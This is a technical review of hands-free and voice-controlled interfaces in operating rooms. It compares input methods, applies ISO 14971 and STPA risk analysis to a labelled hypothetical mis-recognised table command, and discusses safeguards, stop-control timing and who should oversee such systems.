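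A mid-air gesture gives no physical sign that it has worked, as a button does when it moves under the finger. Steinke, Muehlenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Visual, Auditory, and Haptic Feedback on Gesture Interaction*, tested visual, auditory and haptic substitutes with 25 non-surgeons and ten surgical participants, two of whom were in their final year of training. Participants sorted Lego bricks with tweezers while speakers played operating-room sounds at 70 decibels. Every 20 or 25 seconds, a colour word appeared on a projected display, and they had to select the colour of its lettering. They moved a pointer with one hand and selected by pinching thumb and finger together twice within 1.35 seconds, a gesture chosen to reduce accidental selections.

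By design, the system ignored some pinches, so participants had to notice and try again. It confirmed the others with a highlight on the display, either alone or with a sound, a vibrating wristband or both. The non-surgeons also tried the task without feedback, which raised their workload and meant they sorted fewer bricks.

Workload was similar across the four types of feedback, and performance did not differ significantly between them in either group. The results slightly favoured the highlight combined with vibration, but not enough to justify choosing it over sound. Participants valued the wristband because room noise can't mask a vibration. Non-surgeons often preferred several signals at once, whereas surgeons more often found all three together intrusive.

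The sound and vibration confirmed only that the system had registered a pinch. A surgeon who selected the wrong item would get the same signals, so they help surgeons notice missed commands but not substitutions. An unexpected signal might warn of a false activation, but the study did not test this.

### Gaze and head movement

A wearable eye tracker has one camera pointed at the pupil and another pointed forwards, and software combines their images to estimate where the wearer is looking. The main difficulty with gaze input is that people also need their eyes to read the screen, so anything they look at may be selected. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem.

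The usual remedy is dwell time, where a look counts as input only after it has lasted for a set period. In his doctoral thesis, *Touchless, Direct Input Methods for Human-Computer Interaction to Support Image-Guided Interventions*, Hatscher (2020) used 1.5 seconds for selecting one of several images on a large screen. This was longer than the common 0.4 to 1 second because early tests had shown that tracking was unreliable near the borders between images. A longer dwell time filters out glances, but a surgeon examining a scan can easily look at it for more than 1.5 seconds and still trigger the input. This does little harm if looking only selects an image. In Hatscher's gaze-only version, however, looking near the top or bottom edge also scrolled through the scan, so an abnormality near the edge could disappear while the surgeon was examining it.

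Hatscher's eye tracker was accurate to 0.6 degrees under ideal conditions, which is about 2 centimetres on a screen 2 metres away. Calibration can drift during use. If the glasses slip, the estimated gaze point moves while the wearer's eyes stay still, and the system may select the neighbouring image. Markers around the screen help the software locate it, but they don't correct for slipping glasses.

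Blinking can also trigger commands by accident, according to *Multimodal human–computer interaction in interventional radiology and surgery* (Schreiter, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), a review of 31 systems that combine inputs. Unger, Black and colleagues (2019) used eye-tracking glasses to test one alternative, gaze gestures, which are deliberate patterns of eye movement. These are harder to make by accident, but the surgeon has to look away from the patient to make them.

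Head and body movements can also be either commands or part of the surgery. Designers have used head direction to steer a pointer, nods to activate a system and leaning to zoom. In *Lean-Interaction*, people who controlled images during a manual task worked faster and with less effort when they leaned than when they used facial expressions. But surgeons also lean forward to see into a wound, so the system has to detect what they are leaning towards.

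### Feet

A pedal is a simple switch, so pressing it is rarely ambiguous, but the right one can be hard to find. Pedals can get lost under the operating table, and surgeons already use them for other equipment, including electrocautery devices, which burn tissue to cut it or stop bleeding. A surgeon who mistakes the cautery pedal for the image pedal could injure the patient.

Pressure-sensitive floors and shoe sensors can't slide out of reach, but they have to distinguish a command from a change of stance. Hatscher used a triple tap for confirmation because surgeons often lift a foot to adjust their posture. Users also couldn't feel the edges of the floor areas that acted as pedals. Holding a foot on one scrolled one image per second for the first three images, then five per second, so resting a foot there for ten seconds would scroll through almost 40 images. Sensors that measure pressure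 under the sole need calibration for each user's weight. Schreiter and colleagues also found reports of balance problems when people used foot controls while standing.

Foot input still did well in the laboratory. Hatscher had 19 people activate a system by double-tapping a foot, extending their fingers or speaking a keyword. The double tap was fastest, at 2.4 seconds, against 3.8 for the hand gesture and 4.0 for the keyword. The system missed 6.3% of double taps, 8.9% of hand gestures and 26% of voice commands. False activations stayed below 1% for every input, but almost nothing in the laboratory could have caused them. The foot figure also excludes presses on the wrong pedal, which may be the more dangerous error.

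### Brain signals

*Introducing a brain-computer interface to facilitate intraoperative medical imaging control* describes an interface in which each on-screen button flickers in its own pattern, and sensors on the back of the head detect which pattern the visual part of the brain is responding to. The surgeon selects a button by looking at it and concentrating, so this interface, too, could register an attentive look as a command the surgeon did not intend.

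Ten orthopaedic residents used it to navigate to set points in a CT scan and missed by an average of 15.5 millimetres. The slices were 1.5 millimetres thick, so an error of that size along one direction would be about ten slices. Some of the error may come from memory, because participants saw a picture of the route beforehand and then had to follow the route without it. They rated the system's response speed 2.6 out of 5. Slow response matters most for continuous scrolling, which runs until the user looks at a stop button.

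Each participant calibrated the device once, at the start, and those with better calibration scores had a better overall impression of it. The sessions were too short to show whether the calibration would last through a long operation. Sweat or a shifting surgical cap could weaken the signal, and the surgeon would then have to stop to recalibrate.

### Combining inputs

Most systems in the review by Schreiter and colleagues use two inputs, typically voice to choose a function and a hand to adjust it. A system can also combine inputs for a single command. It can use one to select a target and another to confirm it, require two to agree, or accept either one.

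*GazeTap* (Hatscher, Luz and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which gaze and foot input interfered with each other when people used them together. Users selected an image with their eyes, which was faster than using their feet alone, and controlled it with their feet. In one design, for example, gaze stayed active throughout, so if a user looked at another image for long enough while scrolling, the foot command would apply to that image instead.

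An alternative design locked the selection with a triple tap, after which the user could look anywhere. However, Hatscher suggests that users might look at their feet instead of the target while tapping, citing an earlier experiment in which people looked at the hand they were using to confirm. The tap also doesn't indicate which image the user meant, so the user has to notice before tapping if the wrong one is highlighted.

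Requiring two inputs to agree on the same command reduces false activations but causes more missed commands. Suppose a system requires both a hand gesture and a double tap, with each sensor wrongly detecting a command in 1% of ordinary movements and Hatscher's miss rates of 8.9% and 6.3%. If the errors are independent, both sensors wrongly detect a command in one in 10,000 ordinary movements (0.01 × 0.01). Both detect an intended command 85.4% of the time (0.911 × 0.937), so the system misses 14.6%. If either input is enough, the system misses fewer commands but has more false activations.

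| Rule | False activations per 10,000 ordinary movements | Missed commands per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gesture alone | 100 | 89 |
| Double tap alone | 100 | 63 |
| Both must agree | 1 | 146 |
| Either is enough | 199 | 6 |

If a surgeon makes a movement every ten seconds that could be mistaken for a command, either sensor alone would cause 3.6 false activations an hour. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce this to about one every 28 hours.

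That calculation fails if one event can falsely activate both sensors, as when a surgeon turns to take an instrument and moves a hand and a foot together. If 20 of each sensor's 100 false activations happened at such moments, the agreement rule would let through about 21 false activations per 10,000 movements (roughly one every 80 minutes) instead of one. If all 100 coincided, the second sensor would prevent none of them.

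A system that accepts either input is also less reliable when both inputs can fail for the same reason. If both sensors depend on one computer that stalls during 30 of every 1,000 commands, the system would miss about 32 commands per 1,000 instead of 6, even with each sensor's own miss rate unchanged. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the combined error rate directly, with people doing realistic work, because multiplying the separate rates can make the system look far safer than it is.

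### Matching the input to the operation

The lighting study supports the earlier point that gestures suit continuous adjustments and speech suits distinct actions. In its final virtual-reality round, five of the six surgeons chose gesture to position the light, and five chose speech to switch it on or off. Gestures are a poor choice when both hands are busy, and one of Hatscher's participants said that physicians would not have their hands free when they want more images. Foot input is better in that situation, as long as the surgeon can stand steadily and isn't already using a pedal for something dangerous. Gaze can select an image quickly, but another input should confirm any action that matters. Brain-signal control is still too slow and imprecise for routine use.

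Offering a choice of inputs helps when noise, blood or a crowded table makes one of them unreliable. Only four of the 31 systems reviewed by Schreiter and colleagues let users control every function with any available input. Each extra input also adds another way for a false activation to happen, so letting users choose freely makes more sense for an image viewer than for an operating table.

Schreiter and colleagues found realistic test scenarios for only seven of the 31 systems, and such tests revealed problems including poor recognition and interference with the team's work. All seven systems controlled image viewers, and none controlled a robot. Surgeons have also used gesture-controlled viewers in some real operations, including six by one surgeon in a trial cited in *Use of Commercial Off-The-Shelf Devices for the Detection of Manual Gestures*. The results above for gesture-controlled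 lights, gaze, pressure-sensitive floors and brain signals all come from laboratories or simulations, where sessions were short and nobody was operating on a patient, so they can't show how often movement during several hours of real surgery would trigger an unintended command.

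## Ranking commands by possible harm and choosing safeguards

Every hands-free interface will get some commands wrong, so its designers have to decide which errors to prevent first and how much inconvenience to accept. They start by listing every command the interface can send. For each one, they ask what happens if the interface misses it, sends it late, sends it when nobody asked or sends it to the wrong device. They rate the severity and probability of the harm and choose a safeguard. Then they check how much risk remains and whether the safeguard has created new risks.

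In a hypothetical keyhole operation on the abdomen, a floor-standing arm holds the camera in a port through the abdominal wall. A few minutes after the anaesthetist tilts the table by voice, the surgeon wants a darker room to see the monitor better and says "light down". Suction noise drowns out the first word, so the recogniser outputs only "down". Because the previous command concerned the table, the language model outputs "table down". The table lowers the patient while the camera stays still, and the port pulls on the abdominal wall.

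### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, judge the remaining risk and keep collecting information once the product is in use. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to it. In the incident, the hazard is the motorised table, the hazardous situation is the table moving while a fixed camera is inside the patient, and the harm is torn tissue.

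Designers can intervene at each of these points by preventing voice commands from controlling the table, stopping the table from moving while the camera is in place, or making it move slowly enough for someone to stop it before it injures the patient. The standard's order of preference is a design that removes the danger, then protective measures such as automatic stops, then warnings and training, so telling surgeons to speak more clearly would be the weakest response to this incident.

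### Tracing unsafe commands

A team can find hazardous situations systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it. STPA covers accidents in which components interact unsafely even though none of them has failed. In the incident, the recogniser transcribed the word it picked up, the language model used context as intended, and the table carried out a valid command, so a search for broken parts would find none.

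*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists four steps in STPA: define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and work out the scenarios that lead to them. The control structure shows who or what gives orders, what carries them out and what information comes back. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), an early use of STPA in surgery, adds that a controller chooses its actions using a model of the equipment's current state. That model can be wrong, as it was here, when the interface still recorded the table as the device in use.

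A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the team applies to every command. For lowering the table, they might produce these entries:

| The command | Example |
|---|---|
| Does not arrive | The team needs the patient lower for chest compressions, and the table stays up |
| Arrives when it is unsafe | The table lowers while a fixed arm holds a camera inside the patient |
| Arrives too early, too late or out of order | The table lowers before the assistant has detached the camera arm |
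| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The table passes the requested height and traps someone's leg |

A command sent to the wrong device appears twice in such an analysis. If "light down" is misheard as "table down", the lamp's list includes the failure to dim the light, and the table's list includes the unsafe lowering of the table. A team that analysed only the lamp would conclude that the error leaves the room slightly too bright, and would miss the table's movement.

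Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, words each entry to name the controller, the type of error, the action and the context. One example is a car's computer that shifts into park while the car is moving. An equivalent entry for an operating room is "the interface provides the table-down command while a fixed camera arm is inside the patient". The context suggests a safeguard, which is to block the command in exactly that situation.

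STPA treats people as controllers, as well as software. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to software that warns of sepsis in premature babies and found twelve unsafe control actions, including a doctor ordering a blood test too late or misreading the warning, and the software failing to raise an alarm. An analysis of a voice-controlled table should likewise include the nurse who could stop it and the anaesthetist who might be moving it by remote control at the same time.

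### Estimating severity and probability

STPA finds unsafe actions but does not estimate how often they happen, and there is little data for making that estimate. FDA's *Follow Instructions for Safe Use of Electrical Operating Room Tables* (2024), a letter from the US medical-device regulator to hospitals, warns that unintended movement can seriously injure patients or prolong operations. The agency believes serious events are rare. For powered orthopaedic tables, FDA lists 168 reports from 2021 to 2025, 25 of which list unintended movement as a problem. We can't calculate a rate from these counts because hospitals under-report and nobody records how often they use the tables.

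A team can test its assumptions with arithmetic. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations a year with the interface and surgeons give 20 lamp commands in each. If one lamp command in 1,000 moves the table instead, the hospital will have 20 unintended table movements a year. If one in 50 of those movements injures the patient, that is 0.4 injuries a year, or one every two and a half years. An interface with a 99.9% success rate for lamp commands could therefore still be unacceptable. A safeguard that stops 90% of the unintended movements would reduce the rate to one injury every 25 years.

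These figures are invented, and a real team would be unsure of most of its own. It can usually judge an error's severity more confidently than its probability. A cautious team assumes that each error will eventually happen, ranks the errors by the worst realistic harm, and uses probability estimates to compare safeguards.

### Five commands compared

The ratings below are illustrative judgements for a keyhole operation on the abdomen and would change for a different operation. In open surgery, for example, the surgeon depends on the lamp to see the wound.

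| Command | Error to prevent | Severity | Chance that the error causes harm | Safeguards | Remaining or new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a CT scan | The wrong scan looks right, or the image covers the live camera picture | Usually minor, but serious if it guides a cut | Low if the surgeon notices | Patient's name and slice number on the image; live picture always visible | The surgeon does not read the label |
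| Dim the light | The room goes dark while staff are handling instruments | Minor to moderate | Low, because everyone can see it | Minimum brightness; no "off" by voice | Someone has to switch the lamp off by hand |
| Change insufflation pressure | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty", or the pressure drops and the working space collapses | Serious | Moderate | Small steps within a preset range; read-back | Lowering the pressure takes longer in an emergency |
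| Move the table | The table moves while a fixed instrument is inside the patient | Critical | High | No movement while an arm is attached; low speed; a pedal the user must hold down | A faulty sensor blocks a necessary movement |
| Activate an energy device | The device burns tissue when nobody is ready | Critical | High and immediate | No voice activation | The surgeon presses the wrong pedal |

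Even a command to enlarge a CT scan could cause harm. Park and colleagues report that VISA responds by putting the scan in the centre of the surgical video. A false activation could hide the tip of an instrument while the surgeon is moving it. Keeping the scan at the edge of the picture would reduce that risk but make the scan smaller and harder to read.

### Excluding functions and limiting movement

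Leaving a function out is the most reliable safeguard. VISA can display patient data but cannot move the robot, so a misunderstood command cannot move it. *Beyond Rigid AI* (Seenivasan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical image-tracking system with even fewer functions. The surgeon can speak casually, but the language model can choose only to start or stop tracking an object. In the invented incident, an interface without table commands could only have applied "down" to the lamp or done nothing. However, someone else would then have to move the table, with the delays and misunderstandings of relaying instructions through a person.

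If a function is worth keeping, its designers can limit how far and how fast the device moves. If the table lowers at 2 centimetres a second and the team needs three seconds to notice and stop it, the patient would drop 6 centimetres. At half a centimetre a second, the drop would be 1.5 centimetres. The distance limit must cover the total movement over a period, because a surgeon who repeats a delayed command could otherwise double the distance. A slow table is a problem when the team urgently needs the patient lower, so the manual control should allow full speed.

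The limit also needs to be independent of the software that controls the table. A separate component that cuts power to the motor after a set time would still stop the table if an error in the main program kept it moving.

### Asking for confirmation

Read-back can help prevent this incident if the interface announces the command it is about to send. A surgeon who hears "Lower the table?" knows that something has gone wrong, but wouldn't know it from hearing the transcript, "down", repeated. The interface can ask only before dangerous actions, so a surgeon who adjusts the lamp 20 times won't hear the question unless the system is about to move the table.

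Asking for confirmation more often would be slower and probably less safe, because people get used to agreeing. In *Safe and usable ensemble formation for networked medical devices* (Yilmaz, Kißmann and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians tried ways of pairing wireless equipment. Their feedback on a method that asked for confirmation in a pop-up window included a warning about "blindly accepting the pop-up". With spoken confirmation, the speech recogniser can also register a "yes" that nobody said.

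Requiring a second input through another channel avoids that weakness. For example, the table could move only while someone holds down a pedal. A surgeon who wanted a darker room would have no reason to press it. However, the pedal occupies someone's foot, and staff can confuse it with other pedals. It also protects against a fault in the voice system only if it works independently of that system.

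### Confidence thresholds

Many recognisers and language models can score each interpretation, and a designer can make the system act only when the score is above a chosen minimum. VISA's language model gives a probability to each possible next step in its workflow, and the software takes the most likely one. Park and colleagues describe no minimum probability, so the software could take an unlikely step because the others were even less likely.

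Thresholds can also look for unclear wording. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, ask a language model to rate each instruction from 0 to 10 for ambiguity, using five different prompts. The software compares the average rating, μ, with the average for instructions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. Its measure of how badly an instruction fits a group is

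|μ − group average| + 0.5 × variance of the five ratings.

Disagreement between the ratings counts against both labels. If the instruction fits only one group well enough, the system gives it that group's label. Otherwise, the system treats the instruction as uncertain and can ask the surgeon to clarify.

The better of two language models recognised 17 of 20 ambiguous instructions and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clear ones. Five of the ambiguous instructions could endanger the patient if misunderstood, and the model caught only three of these. Half of the test instructions were ambiguous, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If two in every 100 commands were ambiguous, the same rates would produce about 21 interruptions, fewer than two of them for ambiguous commands. Raising the threshold for flagging a command would reduce interruptions, but the model would miss more ambiguous commands.

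A check like this might stop the command "down", which does not name a device. It is less likely to do so after the language model has added the device name, because "table down" is clear. The check therefore has to examine the original transcript.

### Checks on the situation and the speaker

A check against the surgical phase can block commands that make no sense at that point in the operation, such as moving the table while instruments are inside the patient. But the check depends on having the correct phase, which a nurse can forget to update and software can infer incorrectly from video. A sensor that detects whether the camera arm is attached would be simpler, and it measures the condition that makes moving the table dangerous. In its letter, the FDA asks staff to check for obstructions before repositioning a table, and a sensor would support that check. Staff must be able to override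 the block, because a patient whose heart has stopped may need the table lowered at once.

Speaker authorisation limits who can give a command. It would not have prevented the incident if the surgeon was allowed to control both the lamp and the table, but it could have if the anaesthetist alone was allowed to move the table. Permissions that are too narrow would get in the way, however. In the liver operation described earlier, assistants made about 80% of the lamp adjustments. Speaker recognition also introduces its own errors, and falsely rejecting the only person allowed to move the table could cause a delay.

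### Fixed rules between the model and the device

Designers can put conventional software between a language model and the equipment, using fixed rules to allow or block each action the model proposes. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot whose model must choose from a list of validated actions, each with a defined format for its details. This prevents the model from inventing an action, but in an operating room the list would include "table down", and the model could still choose it by mistake.

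A better rule for this case is to move the table only if the original transcript contains the word "table". The software would then reject a command in which the model had inferred the device from context. Surgeons would have to name the table every time, which is less convenient than speaking freely. The rule would also fail if the recogniser transcribed "light" as "table", so read-back would still be needed.

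Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested SafeGate, a more elaborate gate for household robots, in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. A language model lists the hazards in a request and any missing information. Fixed rules then authorise the request, reject it, or defer it until a person resolves the problem. SafeGate rejects a request if it poses a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and asks a question if critical information is missing.

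SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe tasks in the benchmark and blocked 6 of the 83 safe ones. The language model GPT-4o, deciding alone, also authorised no unsafe tasks but blocked 40 safe ones. With only 100 unsafe tasks tested, either system's true failure rate could still be about 3%. SafeGate was also less cautious with ambiguous requests. It deferred 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, and authorised some of the others.

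The rules can act only on hazards that the language model has identified. Lowering an operating table is a normal request, so SafeGate might authorise "table down" unless its description of the room included the attached camera arm. The rules also assess only whether a request is dangerous, not whether it came from the surgeon.

### Safe states and manual control

The right response to a fault or an unclear command depends on the device. A table should stop and hold its position, and a lamp should keep its brightness. An insufflator should usually continue regulating the last confirmed pressure, because stopping the gas could let the abdomen collapse around the instruments. An energy device should switch off. When SafeGate detects a violation, it halts the robot and blocks all further actions. This would suit the energy device but could be dangerous for the insufflator.

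Stopping the table would not end the invented incident. The patient would still be too low, with the port pulling on the abdominal wall, and returning the table automatically could cause more injury if something had shifted. Someone has to look at the patient and then move the table or release the camera arm. This requires a manual control that works whatever has happened to the voice system.

Two recalls show why the design of the manual control matters. According to FDA, a Maquet operating table could stop responding when staff used it alongside other equipment, including high-frequency surgical devices. Neither the remote control nor the override panel on the table worked when this happened. In the other recall, a fault affected the infrared remote of a Meera table, but FDA's notice said staff could still use the corded control or the override panel. A hospital should therefore test the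 manual control with the voice system switched off, and again with an energy device running nearby.

### SurgicalRoomAgent as a design

SurgicalRoomAgent, the prototype from September 2026, has some of these safeguards. Zhou demonstrates the design with a lamp and video sources, but the paper's introduction also lists operating tables and electrosurgical units as equipment that staff need to control. Working through the incident with this design shows what it would need to control a table safely.

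The system assigns permissions by role. Only a surgeon or administrator, for example, should be able to generate a surgical report, but device control is open to "any", the default role when the system does not know who the user is. The permissions thus protect the report more strictly than the equipment. Users log in with a token that lasts 24 hours, and Zhou describes no check on whose voice gives a command, so a person who walks past the microphone could have the same control over the devices as the surgeon.

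The language model that separates commands from chatter must classify all speech as one or the other. Zhou dropped a middle category for incomplete speech, arguing that a simpler choice would reduce mistakes, but gives no accuracy figures. If the model classified a cut-off phrase such as "down" as a command, the planning model would have to guess which device it referred to.

The system starts the devices while the planning model is still writing its reply, so the surgeon would receive "Lowering the table" when the table was already moving, too late for the message to serve as a read-back. Zhou estimates that starting early reduces the delay by about 30%, though all of the paper's latency figures are theoretical estimates. Even if they are right, a designer could start lamps early and make tables wait for confirmation.

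Other features offer partial protection. The limits on brightness and similar settings prevent impossible values but allow an unwanted movement within the normal range. The system can leave instructions for some functions out of the model's input, depending on the user's role, the connected devices and the surgical phase, but Zhou does this mainly to save space. The paper describes no later rule that rejects tasks unsuited to the surgical phase. The input also contains safety rules, but a language model can fail to follow written instructions. An audit log records critical operations, which helps after an incident.

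Zhou does not describe ranking commands by harm, reading them back before acting, requiring a second input, or setting a minimum confidence for acting on a command. The paper also does not describe a safe state for each device or a manual control that works if the system fails. SurgicalRoomAgent has been tested in the laboratory but not in a large clinical trial, and Zhou reports no rate of wrong commands. The existing design may be reasonable for controlling a lamp, but the evidence does not support using it to move a patient.

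### Connecting devices from several manufacturers

A lamp, a table and a voice interface may come from three companies, each of which knows only part of the risk. The IEEE 11073 SDC (Service-oriented Device Connectivity) standards give medical devices a common way to find each other on a network, exchange data and request changes. A device that offers information or functions is called a provider, and a device that uses them is called a consumer. In the invented incident, the table is a provider and the voice interface is a consumer.

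SDC lets the table's manufacturer exclude functions from remote control at the table itself. According to *Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room* (Wickel, Vossel and colleagues, 2023), other devices can read the values of a provider (here, the table) but can change them only through operations its manufacturer has listed. If the manufacturer leaves out "lower", the language model has no SDC operation to call for lowering the table, even if it misinterprets the surgeon.

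For functions that remain available, Wickel and colleagues cite a method that works like the held pedal. The controlling device repeats an identifiable signal for as long as the user wants the action, and the controlled device returns to a safe state if the signal is late or lost. The standards could support this method, but they had no way to ensure that the network delay was short enough for a given use. Delays were acceptable in an earlier test of robot control through SDC, but the test used an isolated laboratory network without the competing traffic of a real operating room.

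The abstract of the IEEE (2024) standard for base requirements states that implementing the protocol is not enough to demonstrate the safety of functions that several devices perform together. The standard sets requirements that let each manufacturer make assumptions about the others, and CEN adopted it in Europe as *EN ISO/IEEE 11073-10700:2025* (2025). A separate part will cover commands from one device to another, the part a voice-controlled table needs most. IEEE lists it as P11073-10703, where the P marks an unfinished project.

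Manufacturers are also reluctant to share risk information. Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms*, surveyed eight manufacturers. Seven did not want to give their risk files to unknown companies on the network, and five wanted to define and limit how others used their devices. The researchers propose a machine-readable profile that lists, for the consumer's designers, what each function needs, such as a certain kind of feedback or a very low chance of error. The operating table's manufacturer could then require confirmation for every movement without revealing its whole risk analysis.

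The proposal does not yet support some useful safeguards. One manufacturer wanted a confirmation window to appear only when a new value would be dangerous in combination with other settings, but neither SDC nor the profile could represent that condition. A similar rule for the table would require confirmation only if the camera arm is attached. Until the standards support such rules, the table's manufacturer would have to enforce this one inside the table or agree on a private solution with the interface's manufacturer.

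Wireless connections also make it possible to control the right kind of device in the wrong room. If a surgeon's interface is paired with the table next door, the surgeon says "table down", sees nothing happen and may repeat the command, moving the other table again. Yilmaz and colleagues warn that linking a table or infusion pump to the wrong control unit could cause catastrophic harm. In their study, five experts compared eight pairing methods, and the two clinicians then tried the three best on a prototype, with printed sheets of paper standing in for the devices. They preferred touching each device with a short-range radio tag, although this was slower than choosing from a list sorted by distance. A trial with two people cannot establish which method is safest, but touch has a clear advantage here because the user must be beside the device to pair it.

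## Keeping people able to notice and stop an error

Some wrong commands will get past every technical safeguard, so a person has to notice them and step in. Being present is not enough, even for a surgeon who gives the commands and stands beside the patient. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that human oversight of medical AI offers more symbolic reassurance than protection, partly because clinicians' working conditions leave them little chance to question a system's output.

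### Four conditions for oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job. A later commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Applied to a command interface, these ideas mean that oversight works only if a named person sees or hears what the system understood, knows when it is wrong, has a working way to stop it, and has time to do so.

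A surgeon whose eyes and hands are busy may not meet any of the four. During keyhole surgery, the surgeon watches the endoscope picture and can easily miss a message on a wall screen. The interface can put the message on the endoscope picture, where it may cover tissue, or speak it aloud in a room where many staff already struggle to hear. A surgeon who operates a robot from a console, one of the two arrangements that Colan and colleagues describe, may not see the operating table.

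Surgeons who see the result of an error do not always recognize it as an error. In the invented incident, where "light down" lowers the table, the endoscope picture would shift, but the surgeon might blame the patient's breathing or an assistant. Gradual changes can make errors easier to notice. VISA takes five seconds to scroll to a new CT slice, so a surgeon who wanted to shrink the image has a chance to notice that it is scrolling instead. If the picture jumped straight to the new slice, the surgeon could mistake it for the right one.

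The surgeon also needs a control that works. Sterz and colleagues call options that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", and give a broken stop button as an example. A working button outside the sterile area is not much better for a surgeon in sterile gloves. Other staff may have a similar problem. Baxter's *TS7500 Surgical Table Data Sheet* ranks the table's controls by priority: the keypad on the column, the cable remote, the foot switch and the wireless remote. A hospital that adds voice control has to find out where voice commands rank. If they outrank the wireless remote, a nurse may not be able to use the remote to stop a movement started by voice.

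### How far the table moves before it stops

VISA only displays images, but a designer could reuse its voice software to control an operating table. With its published settings, the software takes an average of 1.97 seconds to recognise the wake word, then records until it detects four seconds of silence. It would therefore take an average of 5.97 seconds, plus the time needed to say "stop", to send the command for transcription, and several language-model steps would follow.

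Baxter gives the TS7500 table's maximum lifting speed as 27 millimetres a second. If the table lowers at the same speed, it travels 16 centimetres in 5.97 seconds. If it tips the patient head-down at its standard maximum of 1.7 degrees a second, it turns about 10 degrees in that time, which moves a point 30 centimetres from the pivot by about 5 centimetres. Baxter (2023) also lists a faster tabletop, which slides lengthwise at 80 millimetres a second and would travel 48 centimetres in the same time.

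A full time budget also includes the time a person takes to react. The next table assumes that someone needs two seconds to notice the movement and decide to stop it, 0.3 seconds to release a pedal, one second to press a button within reach, and half a second to say "stop". The always-listening option uses the 1.29-second delay that Davila and colleagues measured for "stop" on their robotic arm. The slower speed is a quarter of the maximum, which is the lowest setting on the TS7500.

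| Way to stop the table | Total time | Movement at 27 mm/s | Movement at 6.75 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a pedal that the user must hold down | 2.3 s | 6 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Press a button within reach | 3.0 s | 8 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Say "stop" to software that always listens for it | 3.8 s | 10 cm | 2.6 cm |
| Say the wake word and "stop" with VISA's settings | At least 8.5 s | 23 cm | 5.7 cm |

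The last row is optimistic. VISA missed about one wake word in nine, and each time the surgeon would have to start again. The four seconds of silence are an even bigger problem, because people who see a table moving unexpectedly tend to shout. If VISA's speech detector picks up their voices, VISA keeps recording instead of carrying out the command.

Zhou's prototype, SurgicalRoomAgent, might be quicker, but a spoken "stop" would still have to pass through several models in turn. Zhou also warns that its single language model could become a bottleneck when several people use the system at once.

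The main stop control for moving equipment therefore has to be physical. It should work with one action, bypass the speech software and the hospital network, and override every other control. The surgeon needs one that can be operated with sterile gloves or by foot, and someone outside the sterile area needs a second one. A spoken "stop" is a useful extra if a small program listens for that word alone and acts immediately. A false activation would do little harm with an operating table, because the table would only stop moving.

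Even a good stop control is too slow for a table moving at full speed. If someone takes 2.3 seconds to release the pedal, mostly because they need time to notice the problem, the table still moves 6 centimetres. Voice-controlled movement therefore has to be slow as well as easy to stop. In the invented incident, a pedal that the user must hold down to move the table would work better than either measure, because the table would never start moving.

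### Who should watch

*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians. Several people in an operating room could share that oversight, but each sees and controls different things.

| Person | Can see | Can reach | Can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The wound or endoscope picture, often not the table | A pedal or sterile stop control | Whether the system understood the command correctly |
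| Circulating nurse | Most of the room, except when fetching supplies or keeping records | Unsterile controls on most devices | Whether to stop a movement, but not always what the surgeon wanted |
| Anaesthetist | The patient's vital signs and part of the table | The table's remote control, if it is kept nearby | Whether the patient can tolerate a new position |
| Remote technician | System logs and any video feed | Only what works over the network | Whether the software is faulty, but not whether the patient is in danger |

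The surgeon is the natural person to oversee image viewing, because nobody else knows which slice the surgeon wanted and a few seconds' delay rarely matters. The anaesthetist is often a better choice for overseeing the table, if they have a stop control within reach and no other urgent task while the table moves. If the anaesthetist is treating a sudden fall in blood pressure, the team can hand the role to the circulating nurse or stop using voice control for the table. In console surgery, an assistant beside the patient may have the best view of both the instruments and the table.

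A remote technician can diagnose a fault or disable the interface between operations, but is poorly placed to stop a movement. The video link may be slow or fail, and the technician may be watching several rooms where almost nothing goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn, using the example of a fleet of self-driving vehicles, that monitoring can be so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind will wander.

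Whoever has the role needs to hear both the original command and the system's interpretation of it. If the surgeon says "light down" and the interface announces "table down", a nurse who hears both can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about the operation, but one who hears only the announcement may assume that the surgeon asked for it.

Naming one person to watch prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else is doing it. Anyone in the room should still be able to stop the table, but only the named person should restart it, after checking the patient. The surgeon has to make clear beforehand that nobody will be blamed for an unnecessary stop. People who won't ask a surgeon to repeat a word, like some in the survey by Hughes and colleagues, may also hesitate to stop the surgeon's table.

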